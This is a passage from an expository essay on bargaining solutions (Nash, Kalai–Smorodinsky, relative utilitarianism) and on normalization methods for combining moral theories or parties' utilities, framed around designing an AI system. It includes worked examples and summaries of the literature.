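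When there are two options and each theory's disagreement utility is set at its worse option, the credence-weighted rule chooses by a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The stakes don't affect these probabilities, but they do matter once several decisions are combined. For example, Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must donate a budget either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian evaluation and the second is the commonsense one.

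| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate problems, the rule requires a coin flip for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one problem, it requires letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which both theories value at 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on how decisions are grouped a serious flaw, because nobody can include every decision they will ever face in one problem, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. The flaw is less damaging for a single bargain over the whole long-term future, but it returns if the AI system applies the rule afresh to each decision instead of carrying out one agreed policy.

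They also examine what the formula implies about risk. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so the rule favors outcomes on which the theories' gains are similar. But each gain is already an expected value, so the rule adds no penalty for ordinary uncertainty. For a donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, with theories that value spending linearly, the rule recommends splitting the money in proportion to credence, which many donors find attractive. But it rates giving the entire sum to one cause, chosen by a coin weighted by credence, just as highly, and those donors would probably reject that.

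Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), defend the proportional split and develop a different bargaining approach to support it. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) presents an earlier version of the idea. It gives each theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, then lets the representatives trade. If they make no deal, each theory keeps its share.

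Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have no such natural starting point, and one of their cases shows how much the result can depend on the choice of disagreement point. A grant-maker is divided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, vegan leaflets score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and eradicating a disease scores 15 on the first and 9 on the second. Suppose the credences are equal and the disagreement point is the lowest score any application gets on each theory, which is 10 for the first and 0 for the second. The Nash solution then funds the eradication. If someone also applies to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the first theory's disagreement utility drops to −50 and the money goes to cash transfers instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt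 suggest computing the lowest scores from the efficient options only, which removes the effect of the rat application.

A disagreement point can also let a theory with very low credence decide everything. Such outcomes are called fanatical, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness is prone to them when an unlikely theory assigns enormous stakes. The Nash solution is less prone to them but not immune. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and must choose between the two theories' favourite options. If the first theory would lose 200 times as much from disagreement as from giving way, while the second would lose hardly more from disagreement than from giving way, the Nash solution selects the second theory's favourite outright.

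They tentatively conclude that the Nash approach is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the packaging problem and its indifference to coin flips. They think the best reason to disagree is that the Nash approach resists fanaticism better. Plant disagrees and tentatively prefers bargaining, partly because he thinks maximizing expected choiceworthiness pushes people towards a fanatical focus on the far future.

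## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which measures each party against its best outcome

The Nash solution avoids choosing a unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution builds a unit for each party from the bargaining problem itself, by comparing the party's gain with the most it could have gained.

A party's ideal gain is its utility at the ideal point minus its utility at the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of its ideal gain. With two parties it satisfies

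(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B),

where m_A and m_B are the utilities at the ideal point. On a diagram, it is the last feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), traces the rule to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied axioms for the two-party case in 1975.

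In the two-party example, each party's best outcome is to get everything, so both ideal gains are 1. The rule therefore requires x = √(1 − x), as equal gains did, and A's share is again 0.618. The two rules agree here because the original utility scales happen to make both ideal gains 1. In general, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the egalitarian solution applied after rescaling each party's utility so that its ideal gain is 1.

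Theorists define the ideal point in two ways. Kıbrıs and Roth take each party's best outcome from those that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, while Treutlein, in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, takes it from all feasible outcomes. The choice makes no difference when the disagreement point is (0, 0). When the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5), the utilities from letting a randomly chosen party decide, A gets 0.630 under the first definition and 0.618 under the second. The calculations below use the first.

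### Why the units drop out

Suppose we replace A's utility U with aU + b, where a is positive. The constant b cancels out of both A's gain and A's ideal gain, and both are multiplied by a, so any given agreement still gives A the same fraction of the ideal gain. Rescaling also doesn't change which agreements are feasible or efficient, so the rule selects the same agreement.

Rescaling B's utility to 10√y makes B's ideal gain 10, and the condition becomes x = 10√(1 − x)/10. A's share is still 0.618, whereas under plain equal gains the same rescaling raised it to 0.990.

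Garrido-Merchán, whose monograph contains the two-party example, wrongly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant and describes it as giving up that property in exchange for monotonicity. This conflicts with the monograph's definition a page earlier, in which the solution replaces only the last of Nash's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example may encourage the mistake, because the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in it until someone changes the units.

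Garrido-Merchán also attributes B's small share under the Nash solution to scale invariance, which supposedly hides B's aversion to risk. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also scale-invariant, and it still gives B less than the half that a risk-neutral B would get, though the penalty is smaller. B gets 0.382, compared with 0.333 under the Nash solution. If B valued a share y at y^0.1, it would get 0.165 instead of 0.091.

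### Giving up independence for monotonicity

Suppose a law prevents B from owning more than 49% of the resources. B was going to get only 38.2%, so the law still allows the original split. But it lowers B's highest feasible utility from 1 to 0.7, and the rule now requires x = √(1 − x)/0.7. A's share rises to 73.5% and B's falls to 26.5%. Under the Nash solution, A's share stays at 66.7%.

By Nash's argument for independence, this is a defect. Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that the law has reduced B's best possible outcome and left A's unchanged, so the old outcome now gives B a larger share of what it could hope for. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, reports the criticism that independence requires the same choice even when the balance of bargaining power has shifted a lot. Nakamura's own condition is weaker, requiring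 consistency only when the parties' best feasible utilities are equal both before and after the options are removed.

In exchange, the rule guarantees that some improvements in a party's options never hurt it. Suppose two parties, A and B, can reach the utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), along with lotteries over them, and get (0, 0) without agreement. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose (1, 0.7) also becomes available. For every utility A might have, B can get at least as much as before, and neither party's ideal gain changes. The Nash solution moves to the new outcome, which cuts B's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both parties to 0.769.

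The Nash solution violates individual monotonicity here. Roth points out that for two parties a weaker version is enough, which requires only that no party loses when new options leave the ideal point unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies this version together with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of parties in identical positions.

The proof works like the one for equal gains, except that the smaller problem must have the same ideal point as the real one. In the two-party example, the smaller problem contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.618, 0.618) and lotteries over them. It is symmetric between the parties, so its outcome must be (0.618, 0.618), and monotonicity then implies the same outcome in the real problem.

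Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* compares the two rules. Among rules that ignore the scale of each party's utility, treat parties in identical positions identically and never pass up an outcome that is better for everyone, only the Nash solution satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity. When the frontier is a straight line, all rules that meet the first three conditions give each of two parties half of its ideal gain.

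Negotiating in stages can still change the result. If A and B first divide half of the resources and then use that agreement as the disagreement point for dividing the whole, A's final share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 0.578 instead of 0.618. The Nash solution has the same weakness, and the shift is slightly larger.

### Two dollars on the ground

The guarantee covers only new options that leave the other party's ideal gain unchanged. Suppose two dollar bills lie along a path that A and B walk separately. A can reach only the first. B can reach the second, and can also take the first if A leaves it. Both value money linearly, and both get nothing without agreement. A's ideal gain is $1 and B's is $2.

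The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $0.67 and B $1.33, because B's best outcome is worth twice A's. The Nash solution gives each party $1, because an even split maximizes the product of their gains. If B couldn't reach A's bill, both solutions would give each party $1. B's ability to reach that bill therefore costs A 33 cents under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Most people would probably prefer $1 each. A doesn't need B's help to pick up a dollar, and it is hard to see why A should pay B for not taking it. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both, and utility functions give no basis for that. If we measure B's utility in units of two dollars, the Nash outcome gives A a utility of 1, the most it could get, and B a utility of 0.5, half the most it could get. On the same scale, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome gives each party two thirds.

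The example's disagreement point is also questionable. Each party can secure a dollar by picking up the nearest bill, so ($1, $1) better describes what happens without an agreement. That point is already on the frontier, so both rules would then select it.

The difference between the rules returns if nobody owns anything at the start. Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide two units of resources. A has no use for more than one unit, while B values each additional amount equally. The numbers are the same as before, but the disagreement point of (0, 0) now makes sense. The Nash solution gives each party one unit, which satisfies A completely and gives B half of what it wants. This will be acceptable to someone who thinks the parties are entitled to equal resources, but someone who thinks parties with conflicting aims should make comparable sacrifices will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution,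 which gives A 0.67 units and B 1.33.

Both rules depend on the disagreement point, but in the two-party example a threat against A moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution less than the Nash solution. The table shows A's share at different values of A's disagreement utility, with B's fixed at 0.

| A's disagreement utility | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.694 |
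| 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.464 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.374 |

A threat that lowers A's disagreement utility also increases A's ideal gain. An equal fraction of the ideal gain is then a larger gain for A, which offsets part of the threat, though B still benefits from making it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution loses this advantage when A's disagreement utility rises. An increase from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.076 to A's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 0.067 under the Nash solution, because B can no longer expect an outcome that leaves A below 0.2, so B's ideal gain shrinks.

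### Three or more parties

Nash's result extends to any number of parties, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky result doesn't. Roth's counterexample needs only three parties. In a story that fits his numbers, A and B each have a plan for the future, and C cares only that the Earth's forests survive, which they do under either plan but not if the parties fail to agree. A's plan gives A, B and C utilities of (1, 0, 1), B's plan gives (0, 1, 1), and disagreement gives (0, 0, 0).

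Each party's ideal gain is 1, so the rule requires the three gains to be equal. A lottery that picks A's plan with probability p and B's plan with probability q yields gains of (p, q, p + q). These are equal only if p and q are both 0. The rule therefore selects (0, 0, 0), although every party would prefer a coin flip between the plans. The Nash solution selects that coin flip, which yields (0.5, 0.5, 1).

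Roth also proves that, for three or more parties, no rule can combine efficiency, equal treatment of identical positions and the weaker form of monotonicity. In the forest case, an efficient rule must give C a utility of 1, because every efficient lottery does. If the problem is enlarged to include every combination in which no party gets more than 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2, the parties' positions become identical, so an efficient rule that treats them equally must give each of them two thirds. C's utility then falls from 1 to two thirds although the ideal point hasn't changed and no option has been removed, which violates the weaker form of monotonicity. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows that the contradiction remains even without the requirement of equal treatment.

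The severity of the failure depends on whether a party can always discard utility, an assumption called free disposal. If C can do this, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes feasible in the forest case and the rule selects it. No alternative is better for all three parties, but (0.5, 0.5, 1) is better for C and no worse for A or B. To carry out the selected outcome, an AI system would have to destroy the forests with probability one half, solely to prevent C from doing better than the others.

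A natural repair is to raise every party's fraction equally until some parties can't gain any more without a loss to others, hold those parties where they are, and continue raising the rest. In the forest case, A and B stop at 0.5 and C continues to 1. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved that this procedure is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, a version of independence that applies when the ideal point stays the same, and a monotonicity condition restricted to comparable problems. Roth's result makes that restriction unavoidable. When the forest case expands into the larger problem, the repaired rule still lowers C from 1 to 0.67, to the benefit of A and B.

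### Whether equal fractions are fair

With free disposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of its ideal gain, as the Nash solution does. Without free disposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee fails, as the forest case shows.

Where the guarantee holds, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does more than the Nash solution for whichever party would otherwise get the smallest fraction. As Nakamura notes, it amounts to maximizing the smallest fraction whenever lotteries are available, and the two procedures differ only in how they treat ties. The designers of an AI system therefore have a quantity to maximize, which the geometric definition doesn't obviously supply. That quantity is not a sum of utilities, though. Even with both parties' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, a weighted sum gives the same division of resources in the two-party example only if B's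 weight is 1.236 times A's. Equal weights would give A 0.75 of the resources.

The philosopher David Gauthier reached nearly the same rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Each party first claims its ideal gain, and its relative concession is the fraction of that claim it gives up. The parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the two-party example, A concedes 33% and B concedes 42% under the Nash solution, while both concede 38% under Gauthier's rule. He argued that a rational party will make a relative concession only if it expects some other rational party to accept one at least as large. He also barred parties from claiming a share of benefits they had no part in producing, and from starting from a position they had improved by making others worse off. Limits like these would rule out some of the threats in the table above.

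It is less clear why a party with a higher ideal point should end up with more. Nakamura's answer depends on whether the party is responsible for its advantage. In the example, Ann and Bob divide some capital, and Ann can produce much more with it than Bob can. If her advantage comes from innate talent or her parents' income, Bob should get more capital to compensate. If both had the same opportunities and Ann simply worked harder, the division should reflect the difference. On this view, scale invariance is a principle of desert, and Nakamura explicitly assumes that utilities are comparable between people. The argument transfers poorly to a bargain over the long-term future, because a party's ideal gain there depends mostly on what it happens to want, which doesn't make it deserve more.

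Treutlein rejects the idea that a higher ideal point makes a larger gain fair. For two parties, he takes fairness to mean splitting the gains equally or according to differences in power, and an equal split makes sense only if the parties share a currency that is worth the same to both. Parties with arbitrary utility functions have no such currency, so he doesn't think fairness in this sense can be assessed. He is concerned instead about parties that contribute little to an agreement and gain a lot from it. He suggests testing for this by asking whether some group of parties could do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves, and concludes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does no better on that test than the Nash solution.

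Treutlein also objects to how the rule treats parties that want the same thing. In his example, two parties share a goal and a third has a different one. The Nash solution gives the pair two thirds of the surplus, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them half, and would do so even if a thousand parties shared their goal. If the parties are value systems, however, this property is useful, because nobody can increase a value system's share by listing it twice under different names.

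## Normalizing by range or variance before adding utilities up

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures each party's gain on a scale from 0 to 1 and equalizes the gains. The gains can also be added up on that scale. Range normalization sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Economists call the rule that maximizes the sum of these utilities relative utilitarianism. In the two-party example, both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the rule gives A 75% of the resources, the same share as maximizing the sum of the original utilities.

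Range normalization is the oldest way to set a scale for adding utilities, and its main rival is variance normalization.

### Four measures of size

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss a family of methods that divide each party's utility function by some measure of its size. The rule then maximizes

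U_A / s(U_A) + U_B / s(U_B),

where s(U) is the size of U. Multiplying U by ten also multiplies s(U) by ten, so the unit cancels. Four measures matter here. In the formulas, E stands for the average over outcomes drawn from some stated probability distribution.

- Range: s(U) = max U − min U.
- Mean-to-maximum: s(U) = max U − E[U].
- Variance: s(U) = √E[(U − E[U])²], the standard deviation. Dividing by it sets the variance to 1.
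- Mean absolute difference: s(U) = E|U(o) − U(o′)|, where o and o′ are two outcomes drawn independently.

The distance between a party's mean and maximum utility is how much it gains by getting its best outcome instead of a random one. It is also the most utility the party would give up to learn its own preferences if it didn't know them.

The table shows the four measures applied to the two-party example, assuming that every division of the resources is equally likely. The last two columns give A's share when the rule maximizes the sum of the normalized utilities and when it equalizes the normalized gains.

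| Normalization | Size of A's utility | Size of B's utility | A's share, largest sum | A's share, equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.618 |
| Mean-to-maximum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| Variance | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.625 | 0.686 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.609 | 0.693 |

A's utility has a variance of 1/12. B's utility has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. Variance normalization therefore makes B's multiplier √(18/12), or 1.225, times A's. The sum is largest where that ratio equals 2√y, so B gets 37.5% of the resources. B gets more than under range normalization because its utility varies less than A's and so gets a larger multiplier. It varies less because the square root rises steeply at first and then flattens, which leaves B fairly close to its maximum under most divisions.

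### Relative utilitarianism

Writers in several fields have proposed the 0-to-1 rule. The mathematician John Isbell used it in a 1959 paper on games, and the philosopher Frederic Schick proposed it in 1971 for social decisions. Ted Lockhart, in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), applied it to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories assigns one value to every theory's best available action and another to every theory's worst.

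*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of modest conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives (a different requirement from Nash's condition of the same name), requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This excludes information about the strength of preferences, because we can tell that someone strongly prefers tea to coffee only by seeing how they compare both with other things. Dhillon and Mertens consider preferences over lotteries and relax the condition so that strength can count. Normalizing by range and adding is then the only method that satisfies their axioms.

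Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, start from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the parties' utilities but leaves the weights open. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. Suppose a party is indifferent between agreement P and a gamble with a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst, and between agreement Q and the same gamble at 50% each. It then prefers P to Q with a strength of 0.2. Karni and Weymark require the group to be indifferent between two options if two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else has a preference. When one party gains 0.2 and another loses 0.2, the weighted sum stays the same only if their weights are equal.

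The argument assumes that a strength of 0.2 counts the same whoever has it, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is a normative judgment. It treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. Robbins had also based the assumption of equal capacity on ethics rather than observation.

Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, turns the rule into a bargaining solution by measuring from the disagreement point. It maximizes the sum over all parties of

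(u_i − d_i) / (m_i − d_i),

where m_i is party i's ideal utility. These are the fractions that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes. Pivato considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, since a normalized sum could otherwise favor an outcome that does.

Pivato's first argument for the rule assumes an arbitrator who thinks giving everything to A is exactly as good or bad as giving everything to B. In the two-party example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore have equal value. If the arbitrator values lotteries by their expected value, every lottery between those points also has that value, so all points on the line u_A + u_B = 1 are equally good. The same reasoning applies to every parallel line, so the arbitrator should choose the feasible point on the highest such line, which is (0.75, 0.5). Pivato thinks a neutral arbitrator could accept the starting assumption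 but doubts that the parties would, because people tend to find their own dictatorship less objectionable than anyone else's.

In Pivato's second argument, someone chooses a rule for a long series of unknown future bargains and is equally likely to occupy each role. Among rules that ignore the unit of utility, relative utilitarianism gives this person the highest expected utility. The proof covers a particular class of random bargains, in which the units vary independently of the rest of the problem.

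*Rational Bargaining* reaches the same rule from its objection to needless coin flips, which, combined with some standard conditions, leaves only relative utilitarianism.

The economist X. Cao proved in 1982 that, for any two-party problem, the Nash solution lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the range-normalized sum. In the example, A's share is 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 0.667 under Nash and 0.750 under the range-normalized sum. This order follows from the gains at the Nash outcome, where A's normalized gain is 0.667 and B's is 0.577. A small shift from that outcome must leave the product of the gains unchanged, so a small further gain for A reduces B's gain by 0.577/0.667, or 0.87, times as much. Moving further towards A therefore raises the sum, while equalizing the gains means moving back towards B.

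Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, narrows Cao's bounds. He defines a compromise rule that gives equal weight to the sum of the two normalized gains and to the smaller gain, and shows that the Nash solution lies between this compromise and the range-normalized sum. In the two-party example, the compromise coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the bound is no tighter.

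Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, derives similar bounds with a different argument. Nash's axioms give different answers depending on whether the parties describe an agreement by their gains over no agreement or by their sacrifices relative to the ideal point. Nalebuff shows that, on the 0-to-1 scale, any solution that gives the same answer either way must lie between the agreement with the largest sum of utilities and the one with equal gains.

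### Sophie and the principle of equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject range normalization because of cases like the following. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

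Under range normalization, telling a lie is as bad according to absolutism as going from the best outcome to the worst is according to utilitarianism. If the best and worst outcomes differ by twenty billion lives, saving Sophie's family of four is worth only 0.00000002% of that difference. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in absolutism would then outweigh the case for lying to save them.

Absolutism dominates ordinary decisions because it puts almost all options at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts nearly all options close together, with only rare cases at the extremes. Range normalization doesn't adjust for how options are distributed between the extremes.

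One proposal, the principle of equal say, is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. This would prevent the choice of unit from settling almost every decision in advance. For example, total utilitarianism ranks populations by their total well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by their average. If we set the units so that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are vastly larger under total utilitarianism, so it determines almost every decision. If we instead set the units so that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism dominates.

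One objection to giving theories equal say is that fairness is owed to people, and giving a theory little influence doesn't wrong it. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they think it can still guide a decision-maker who finds that theories have no true common scale, or who wants to keep very unlikely theories from controlling every choice. The objection is weaker when the parties are people, who can complain about unequal influence.

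The principle of equal say also counts against mean-to-maximum normalization. Suppose one theory rates nearly all options as good and a few as terrible, while another reverses those values, rating nearly all options as bad and a few as excellent. The first theory's mean is close to its maximum, so it gets a large multiplier, while the second gets a small one. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli had mentioned this normalization only to argue that Lockhart's choice of the range was arbitrary.

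Normalizing by variance or mean absolute difference reduces the advantage of theories like absolutism, but the amount depends on which options the distribution includes. Suppose absolutism forbids one option in ten, which gives its 0-to-1 utility a standard deviation of 0.3. Variance normalization then permits Sophie's lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is below about 119 lives. Variance is much more sensitive to rare extremes than mean absolute difference because it squares deviations. A one-in-a-quadrillion probability of options that affect ten billion lives is enough to raise the utilitarian standard deviation to 316 lives. With mean absolute difference, such options would need a probability of about four in a billion to prevent the lie.

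### Two ways to make equal say precise

The geometric argument for normalizing by variance treats a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A party that is indifferent among all options has equal coordinates and no influence on the decision. Points with equal coordinates form a line, and a party has more influence the further its point lies from that line. To give every party equal influence, we therefore rescale their utilities so that all their points are the same distance from the line.

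With two options, a party that scores them at −4 and 1 is 3.54 from the line where both options score the same, and a party that scores them at 3 and 4 is 0.71 from it. Giving the parties equal say requires multiplying the second party's utility by five relative to the first's. For any fixed number of options, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance.

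The result depends on how we measure distance. We could instead add up the differences along each coordinate, or take only the largest difference. Suppose one party scores four options at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another scores them at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Distance measure | Distance for 0, 0, 1, 1 | Distance for 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Normalization it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.71 | Variance |
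| Sum of the differences | 2 | 1 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | Range |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike. They concede that this does not settle the matter and that infinitely many other distance measures exist. The argument does rule out mean-to-maximum normalization.

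Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when all combinations of other votes are equally likely. They imagine a decision-maker who doesn't yet know how their credence will be divided among theories, and ask what happens if one theory receives slightly more credence. The probability that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference between the options' normalized utilities under that theory. Mean absolute difference normalization makes this probability, averaged over pairs of options, equal for all theories.

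But the importance of each reversal under a theory is also the difference between the two utilities, so the expected benefit of the extra credence is proportional to the squared difference. The average squared difference between two random options is twice the variance, so giving all theories the same expected benefit leads to variance normalization. The proof requires measuring the benefit on the same scale used to make the decision.

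They prefer the version that counts importance, since getting one's way about a pinprick matters less than getting one's way about a million deaths. They tentatively recommend variance normalization because it is the only one that follows from both the geometric and the voting argument. Hausman claimed that preferences allow only one method of comparison, the 0-to-1 rule, but these constructions show that preferences allow many.

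### Normalizing once or in every decision

Lockhart applied his principle anew in each decision, using only the options available at the time. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that, applied this way, any method that uses only statistics such as range or variance can give circular recommendations. The table shows the values that three theories assign to three options.

| Theory | Credence | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
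|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalizing gives every theory's preferred option the same advantage, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Option 2 beats option 1 by 70% to 30%, option 3 beats option 2 by 70% to 30%, and option 1 beats option 3 by 60% to 40%. Over all three options, the theories already have the same range and the same variance, so normalizing once over the full set gives weighted sums of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for options 1, 2 and 3. Option 3 then ranks above option 2, and option 2 above option 1, in every decision.

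Normalizing once, rather than separately for each decision, also allows the stakes of a decision to differ between parties. Whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but normalizing separately would treat it as mattering equally to both.

The drawback is that someone has to know roughly where each available option lies in the distribution of all options that might ever arise, and nobody knows this with any confidence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this because they are describing which choice would be correct and leave open how people should try to find it. The designers of an AI system would need a procedure for finding it. If they want the system to carry out one agreement about the whole future, they have to normalize only once.

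### Armstrong's tests

Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord but reached a different view from theirs. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls the 0-to-1 rule the dumbest of the normalizations but finds that it is the only one that passes all his tests. He applies the tests to policies, which specify what an agent will do in every situation, and gives all policies equal weight.

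Under the reversal test, two parties with exactly opposite preferences should get the same multiplier. In the two-party example, the distance from B's mean utility to its maximum is one third. For B's exact opponent, which values B's share y at −√y, the distance is two thirds. Mean-to-maximum normalization therefore fails the test, giving B twice its opponent's multiplier even though any change in the division raises one party's unnormalized utility by as much as it lowers the other's.

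Variance normalization fails the duplicates test, which requires that listing an option twice change nothing. Suppose an AI system can protect a forest, which only A values, build a telescope, which only B values, or do neither. With equal weight on each option, both utilities have a variance of 0.222, and the forest and the telescope tie. Now suppose the list has two ways of protecting the forest, which differ only in the color of the ink on the order. A's variance rises to 0.25 and B's falls to 0.188. B's multiplier is then 15% larger than A's, so the system builds the telescope.

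The last test concerns differences between worlds that no party cares about. Suppose the system is equally likely to face a decision that only A cares about or one that only B cares about, and each decision has a good and a bad option. Before B's decision, the system observes which of a hundred equally likely shades a distant star has, so a policy can now specify a separate choice for each shade. Almost all policies choose well for about half of the shades, so B's expected utility hardly varies between them. The variance of B's expected utility falls by a factor of 100, so variance normalization multiplies B's utility by a factor ten times as large as before. The best and worst policies for B are as far apart as before, so range normalization leaves B's multiplier unchanged.

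| Test | Range | Mean-to-maximum | Variance | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preferences | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Duplicate options | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Irrelevant differences between worlds | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Armstrong considers the last row a serious problem for variance normalization, because it means nobody can ignore the irrelevant features of the universe.

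But variance normalization's failures come largely from giving every policy equal weight. If the two ways of protecting the forest share the weight of one, the telescope gains nothing. In the star example, giving little weight to policies whose choice depends on the star would remove most of the effect. A commenter on the companion post *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* similarly saw no reason to treat strategies as interchangeable labels, since they have internal structure, such as doing one thing after one observation and another after a second.

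Range normalization also has a weakness that these tests don't cover. Its scale depends on the worst outcome, and Armstrong thinks this may invite extortion. He finds mean-to-maximum normalization the most appealing in principle, because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. He responded to the complaint that range normalization depends on remote possibilities by arguing that the range covers only the expected utilities of policies the agent could follow, so a wonderful outcome that no policy makes likely has little effect. A commenter pointed out that finding the extremes requires searching through all policies, whereas a random sample is enough to estimate a variance.

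### Choosing the distribution

Variance normalization requires choosing a distribution over outcomes, and in the two-party example that choice can produce any division in which B gets something. With equal weight on all divisions, A gets 0.625 of the resources. With weight only on the two outcomes in which one party takes everything, both utilities have a variance of 1/4, and A gets 0.75, the same as under range normalization. A commenter on Armstrong's post preferred a distribution of this kind, in which a randomly selected theory chooses its favorite policy.

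If nearly all the weight falls on divisions close to one in which B gets 10%, variance normalization selects that division. Near it, a small change in B's share changes B's utility by 1/(2√0.1), or 1.58, times as much as it changes A's. B's multiplier is therefore 0.632 times A's. If y is B's share, the sum is largest where 2√y = 0.632, so B gets 10%. Concentrating the weight near any other division that gives B a positive share likewise selects that division.

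Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence. This prior doesn't change as the person learns, so the scale stays fixed. Different parties may have different priors, though. Cotton-Barratt et al. reply that any coherent method of combining preferences already needs shared probabilities, so variance normalization adds no new problem. This reply doesn't settle whose probabilities the designers of an AI system should use, and those probabilities determine the division in the two-party example.

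The commenter who suggested giving a dollar the same value under every theory also looked for a scale that requires no distribution. They proposed measuring the distance from the outcome the rule selects to each party's best outcome, and setting this distance to 1 for everyone. They withdrew the idea after noticing that it favors parties already close to their best outcome, since their small distances give them large multipliers. In the two-party example, giving A everything, giving B everything and giving A 56% are all consistent with the rule. Measuring instead from the disagreement point to the selected outcome gives the scale that the Nash solution implies, and A gets two thirds.

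## When every party's best outcome is the entire accessible universe

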